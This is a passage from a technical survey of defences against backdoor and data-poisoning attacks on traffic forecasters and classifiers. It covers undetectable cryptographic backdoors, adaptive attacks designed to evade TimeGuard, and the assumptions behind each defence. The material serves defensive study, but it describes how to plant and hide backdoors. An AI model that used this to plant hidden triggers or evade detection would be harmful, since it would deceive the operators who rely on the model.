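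BackTime would be much harder to reverse. Its target pattern isn't a copy of its trigger, so the refinement above would fail and the search could no longer favour candidates where the two are similar. Its trigger also changes from moment to moment. Discarding unresponsive channels may still be useful. It might also help trigger-search defences such as IMS, which may have failed on forecasters because it searched all the channels at once.

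The competition's poisoning was also concentrated in one stretch covering a thirtieth of the series. If an operator had trained 51 models, each on an equal block of that series, the poison would have reached only three of them, and the median would have stayed within the narrow limits calculated above.

The control model, which had no trigger to find, puzzled many teams. ESA Sports entered zeros for it by hand after their search repeatedly failed to settle on an answer. An inspector also needs a rule for deciding when a search has found nothing, and comparison with a clean model would help to set that rule.

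Entrants only had to find the triggers, so the competition didn't test whether a reconstruction is accurate enough to remove a backdoor. An operator could add the recovered trigger to ordinary histories, keep the recorded futures and fine-tune the model on the result. This would train the model to ignore the trigger, but it would require some real data with mostly genuine futures.

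## Whether poisoned data can always be told from clean data

Every defence without a clean set relies on some sign of the backdoor, such as a loss that falls too fast or a window that looks too much like its neighbours. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no such sign can work in general, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger cannot be told apart from the dataset's other features. If they are right, a defender with no clean set must assume something about the data or the attack, and the defence may fail whenever that assumption is false.

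### A trigger as an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues created one backdoor by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Each altered photograph still shows a cat and is labelled "cat", and an honestly collected dataset could include similar pictures.

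A model trained on data nobody has tampered with can still respond to a trigger. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and an attacker can make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball" by adding a small one to a picture of something else. Similarly, antlers make models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

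The same reasoning applies to the four-step wobble in traffic described earlier, which could be a warning of a queue or the work of an intruder. If the recorded numbers are the same either way, a method that receives only those numbers gives the same answer both times, so it must be wrong in one case. A better algorithm can't help, because the cases differ only in where the numbers came from.

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, avoids this problem by assuming something about the genuine data. For instance, if genuine readings follow a bell curve, a statistician can limit how far false ones move the average. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that almost no such description exists for photographs. Traffic data has more known structure, including daily cycles and the time cars take to travel between sensors, but Nguyen and colleagues leave using relations between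 channels to future work.

The argument also implies that a trusted clean set would help against only some triggers. It would help against the hats, because it would show that hats have little to do with whether a picture contains a cat, but not against the tennis ball, because the model learned that rule from clean data. A forecaster could have the same weakness. If a brief dip in flow usually precedes a jam, anyone who can fake the dip can cause a false forecast, even if nobody tampered with the training data.

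### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that they tie to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any property that an example either has or lacks. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. Then

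strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because a few more pictures of it quickly improve the model's answers, while sky and grass are weak features. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that occurs in the same number of examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by noting that a trigger should work poorly on a model that never saw it in training and well on a model trained on all p poisoned examples. So g must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. They add that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to look for the planted one instead.

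Both steps are open to question. The rise must happen at some value of k, but not necessarily the one the defence measures. In one of their tests, with 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor was already fully learned at that value, so its measured strength was about zero. The score that should have separated poisoned from clean examples had an AUROC of only 60.9%. Training on smaller subsets raised it to 99.34%, but they had noticed the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned. A defender also has a good reason to treat the two kinds of feature differently. A forecaster needs the genuine warning signs of an accident, which may be rare and strong, but loses nothing by forgetting a planted wobble.

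The defence works as follows:

1. Train 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset.
2. Use them to estimate how much each training example affects the output on every other example.
3. Search many times for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another.
4. Remove the 10% of examples that appear most often in these groups, and train again.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that an exact search would find the poisoned examples if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the estimates in step 2 are accurate enough. An exact search is impractical, so step 3 approximates it.

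They tested the strongest-feature defence on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Without it, the models gave the correct class for between 11% and 76% of triggered images. With it, they did so for 83% to 85%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival method, inverse self-paced learning, did better on six of the eight attacks. It assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model to classify clean ones, which may be false when the attacker leaves the labels correct. On one such attack, which poisoned 10% of the data, inverse self-paced learning reached 71.27%, compared with 84.66% for the strongest-feature defence. None of the eight tests used the hats, so they don't show how well the defence works against a trigger that looks natural.

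Applying the method to a forecaster would take a great deal of computing time. Nguyen and colleagues needed an average of 2,134 seconds to train an undefended model on PEMS03. Even if training on half the data took half the time, training 100,000 models would take more than three years on the same equipment.

### What a few trusted points can add

A little outside information can sometimes settle what the data alone can't. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies datasets in which only a share α of the points is genuine, where α may be well below one half. If half the points are genuine and the other half have the same distribution except for a large shift, no method can tell from the data alone which half is genuine, but a method can return one answer for each half.

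Charikar and colleagues call this list-decodable learning. The method returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one of them is accurate to within some error ε. A short list is often enough because false points that resemble the genuine ones can't move the answer far, while those that look very different form a separate group that the method can detect. A group must contain about a share α of the data to pass for the genuine part, so only about 1/α groups can be large enough.

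In semi-verified learning, the defender also has a few checked points and uses them to choose from the list. The number of checked points needed grows only with the logarithm of m, so doubling the length of the list adds a fixed number of points.

For example, suppose a file contains 1,000 readings of a road's traffic at eight in the morning, of which only 250 are genuine. The readings form four equal groups, centred on 100, 140, 180 and 220 vehicles, each with a standard deviation of 10. Any of the four averages could be the true one. An inspector then counts 143 vehicles one morning. That is 0.3 standard deviations from 140, but 3.7 from 180 and 4.3 from 100, so 140 is almost certainly right. Using the inspector's count alone to estimate the true average would give a typical error of 10 vehicles. Using the average of the group centred on 140 reduces this to about 0.6, provided that all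 250 of its readings are genuine.

The general guarantee is much looser than this example suggests, because false readings can be mixed in with the genuine group. When estimating an average from data of which at most half is genuine, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of roughly σ/√α, where σ is the spread of the genuine data and α is the fraction that is genuine. Here that would be about 20 vehicles, ignoring constants. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier methods produced only lists of low-accuracy estimates, so the one chosen using the trusted points was inaccurate too.

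BackTime limits its target pattern to 0.4 standard deviations, so the false forecast could fit within the error that the theory allows. The attacker also doesn't have to outnumber the clean examples. Most of the data in a typical backdoor attack is genuine, and the backdoor survives because it makes almost no difference on ordinary inputs.

Testing on random trusted windows is a poor way to choose between a clean forecaster and a backdoored one. In Lin and colleagues' tests, poisoning raised FEDformer's error on clean inputs by less than 4%. Such a small difference could easily fail to show up in a handful of trusted windows, and an operator who saw it might put it down to chance.

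Trusted data would be far more useful if the defender already suspected a particular pattern. Suppose a search picks out a cone-shaped rise that starts at 3% of the time steps in the suspect PEMS03 data. If the pattern were natural and its occurrences independent, the chance of a whole secured day without one would be

0.97²⁸⁸ ≈ 1 in 6,500

One day of trusted readings could then be strong evidence that someone planted the pattern. This is only a calculation, and it depends on finding the right pattern first. The day would also have to be typical, since a natural pattern might occur only on certain weekdays or in certain weather.

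A defender with no trusted points can try guessing. Charikar and colleagues note that if k verified points are enough to solve a problem, about (1/α)ᵏ random draws of k untrusted points should include one made up entirely of genuine points. By the earlier estimate, about 81% of PEMS03 windows don't train the backdoor into a model, so ten widely spaced windows have a 12% chance of all being harmless. Twenty such draws have a 92% chance of including at least one harmless set. But the defender doesn't know which set is harmless, and ten windows are probably too few to repair a forecaster.

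### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors can escape detection even when the defender has the whole model and knows that its training data is clean. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make the model approve any application by changing minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

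One of their proofs concerns a defender who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier with digital signatures, a cryptographic tool for proving who sent a message. The backdoor responds only to inputs with a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. The defender then has no computationally feasible way to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Even a defender who has seen other triggered inputs can't make a new one.

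Another proof covers a defender who also has the weights and the training data. It applies to the learning method Random Fourier Features, and a similar result holds for a simple neural network with one hidden layer. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and statisticians believe.

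A trusted clean set doesn't solve this problem. The training data was never poisoned, so sorting it would find no poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent, the process behind fine-tuning. It is an open question whether the backdoors hidden in the random numbers can too.

These proofs don't apply to BackTime, whose attacker alters the data but doesn't control the training. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because methods such as spectral signatures can find them. But spectral signatures had almost no effect on forecasters, so this reasoning is less reassuring for them. No one has proved whether an efficient test can find BackTime's poison.

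The results matter more to an operator who downloads a forecaster or pays a company to train it. The proofs concern classifiers, but they suggest that no inspection of a finished model can rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss checking the training instead, which would require the company to prove that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers the client supplied or could verify. This is much more work than ordinary training, and it doesn't suit a client who is also paying for the company's expertise in designing the procedure.

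### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. A defender who can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one can use a procedure that produces a safe model from either. For example, throwing the model away and training a new one on trusted data removes any backdoor. The difficulty is to achieve the same result with less data or computation.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method draws on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 40 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 63, and asks the program for three results:

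- 40 + 63 = 3
- 25 − 63 = 62
- 3 + 62 = 65

The user never asks for 40 + 25 directly, so it doesn't matter if that is one of the faulty inputs. Each run uses three answers and therefore gives a wrong result at most about 45% of the time. After many runs with different random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the idea to models that predict a number. Suppose the true relation is y = 3x + 2, and a backdoored model gives the right answer almost everywhere but returns 0 at x = 10. The defender asks for the predictions at x = 4 and x = 7, which are 14 and 23, and extends the straight line through them to x = 10, which gives the correct value, 32. When the model has many input variables, the defender chooses random pairs of points on lines through the input of interest and takes the median result. If the attacker has corrupted the predictions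 at only a few points, the defender will rarely choose one of them.

The line method differs from a simpler defence, which adds random noise to an input and combines the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that this simpler defence depends on knowing how large the attacker's changes can be. According to the later paper, an attacker can also spoil every input close to the one under attack. The line method avoids this by querying points drawn from the whole range of ordinary inputs.

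The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The true relation is close to a linear function, a polynomial or another suitably simple function. For yes-or-no inputs, this includes small decision trees.
- The inputs follow a known distribution. For the basic linear method, they spread evenly over a region without holes or dents.
- The model is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs.

The defender can check the last assumption with a few honest samples, and the basic linear method needs no others. But a defender whose only data might be poisoned has no honest samples for this check. The attacker in this work controls the model and chooses which input to attack, but can't change the true data.

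Small errors also grow when the defender extends a line. In the example above, if the prediction at x = 7 is too high by 0.5, the result at x = 10 is too high by 1. With n inputs, the basic guarantee requires the original model's errors to be 20n times smaller than the permitted final error. A PEMS03 forecaster receives 12 readings from each of 358 sensors, so n is 4,296 and the factor is about 86,000. To guarantee a final error of 17, close to that of an ordinary PEMS03 forecaster, the original errors would have to be about 0.0002. If a forecaster used only one sensor's 12 readings, the factor would still be 240.

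The method is therefore of little practical use for traffic forecasting, where the true relation is unlikely to be so nearly linear. It does show that a backdoor can be possible to remove even when it is impossible to detect, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could lead to practical defences.

### Attacks designed to evade sorting

The history of sorting defences supports the argument that each one depends on an assumption. Early methods, including spectral signatures, relied on the assumption that poisoned and clean examples separate in a model's internal features. Khaddaj and colleagues recount that Qi and colleagues then designed adaptive attacks that removed this separation and succeeded against such defences.

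Nguyen and colleagues later noted that sorting by internal features can fail even on images when the trigger varies from input to input or works only on certain classes. In forecasting, sorting can fail even if the attacker doesn't adapt to it, because outputs are continuous and signals are diluted, as described earlier, and because different forecasters represent the same series in very different ways internally.

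TimeGuard compares the recorded windows directly, so removing the separation in a model's features wouldn't defeat it. Nguyen and colleagues tested it against an adaptive version of BackTime that they designed. The attacker knows about both of TimeGuard's filters and has a backcaster trained on clean data. The attack makes poisoned windows less alike and makes their histories easier to reconstruct from their futures. The table gives the results on PEMS03.

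| Forecaster | BackTime: triggered error without → with TimeGuard | BackTime: FDER | Adaptive: triggered error without → with TimeGuard | Adaptive: FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 10.760 → 41.232 | 0.847 | 13.779 → 30.035 | 0.751 |
| SimpleTM | 9.131 → 36.626 | 0.875 | 10.744 → 22.393 | 0.754 |
| TimesNet | 22.713 → 40.052 | 0.701 | 21.507 → 39.298 | 0.726 |
| Average | 14.201 → 39.303 | 0.808 | 15.343 → 30.575 | 0.744 |

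TimeGuard's average rating fell from 0.808 to 0.744, still well above 0.5. The attack also became slightly weaker. Without a defence, the forecasts were 8% further from the attacker's target than under ordinary BackTime, and the clean error rose from 17.607 to 18.791. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that making the poisoned windows less alike weakens the attack, as their analysis of a simplified forecaster suggested.

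The adaptive attack was stronger than ordinary BackTime against the defended models, which an attacker who expects TimeGuard would care more about. It brought the average forecast 22% closer to the target, and SimpleTM's forecast 39% closer. Most of the rise in clean error came from TimesNet. Clean error rose by less than 2% on the other two forecasters, too little to alert an owner.

Giving priority to unusual windows still helped TimeGuard. When Nguyen and colleagues expanded the pool by loss alone, the average rating under the adaptive attack dropped to 0.543. The attack therefore hadn't made the poisoned windows as varied as clean ones. This may be partly because the attack changed only how it generated the triggers. The poisoned windows still shared one target shape, which covers seven of the eleven altered steps.

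The people who designed the defence also designed this one adaptive attack. They tried nine combinations of its two main settings, but an independent team with more time might find a stronger attack. This test is better than none, but it doesn't establish that TimeGuard would survive a determined attacker.

#### When the poison imitates common patterns

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that TimeGuard may miss poison that imitates a common pattern, such as a nearly straight upward trend, because the poison may not stand out in either its loss or the comparison with its neighbours. The defender then has to choose between discarding many genuine examples of the pattern and keeping the poisoned ones. This limit is close to what Khaddaj and colleagues argue.

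The closest test of TimeGuard against poisoned data that imitates clean data combined the Manhattan attack, which takes its trigger from real readings, with a rising target. TimeGuard did well on PEMS03, with an average rating of 0.856 and only a 1.4% rise in clean error. But a trigger taken from real data isn't necessarily a common pattern, so this result doesn't show how TimeGuard would handle closer imitation.

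Close imitation has a drawback for the attacker too. Suppose a model can't distinguish 470 planted triggers from 1,000 genuine stretches that look the same but have ordinary futures. If training minimises squared error, the model will forecast the average of all 1,470 futures, which is only 32% of the way from the ordinary forecast to the target. The attacker avoids this conflict if the genuine futures also resemble the target, but then the pattern really is usually followed by something like the target, and the model would have learned much of this rule without poisoning. It would be a natural backdoor like the tennis ball, and cleaning the data couldn't remove it.

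An attacker can imitate a pattern closely enough to confuse a filter without imitating it so closely that genuine examples cancel the backdoor. Nobody has measured how wide this range of similarity is for real time series.

### What each defence assumes in place of trust

The table shows the assumption behind each main approach that needs no clean examples to repair or train a model, and when that assumption is plausible for time series.

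| Defence | Assumption in place of trust | When it is plausible for time series |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's features | Possibly for whole labelled recordings, but rarely for windows with a few attacked channels |
| ABL, E2ABL and HARVEY | The backdoor is easier to learn than the real task | For labelled recordings with a simple trigger, but not for forecasters whose losses converge early |
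| Meta-Sift | A model trained on clean data does badly on poisoned data | When conditions are stable, so that genuine storms or holidays don't look like poison |
| Strongest-feature defence | The trigger affects the model more than any equally common feature | When rare genuine events have weaker effects, and training is very cheap |
| TimeGuard | Poisoned windows resemble one another unusually closely | When the attacker reuses a target shape that is uncommon in clean data |
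| CLP | The trigger works through unusually sensitive parts of the model | When a small trigger causes a very large change in the output |
| DHBE | A sound model can ignore small, brief changes | For some classification tasks, but not when the latest readings matter |
| FRED | The generator's own training data is clean | When a trustworthy generator of similar series exists |
| DPA and other voting methods | The attack reaches only a minority of the models | When the attack was brief, or came through a few of many sources |
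| Line method for removal | The true relation is simple and the model is already very accurate | For small, nearly linear systems with few inputs |

Khaddaj and colleagues point out that voting also requires patterns common enough to appear in most parts of the data to be sufficient for good predictions, because each model is trained on only one part. They consider this unrealistic for many real datasets, because important features often appear in only a few examples. In traffic data, accidents and public holidays could cause this problem.

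Most of the assumptions are about things the attacker chooses, such as the shape of the trigger or how much the poisoned examples vary. The operator can't enforce these assumptions, and an attacker who knows the defence has a reason to violate them. Voting by periods of time relies instead on an assumption about how long the attacker had access. The operator can make that assumption more plausible with ordinary security measures, such as keeping dated copies of the readings offline and checking who has changed the archive.
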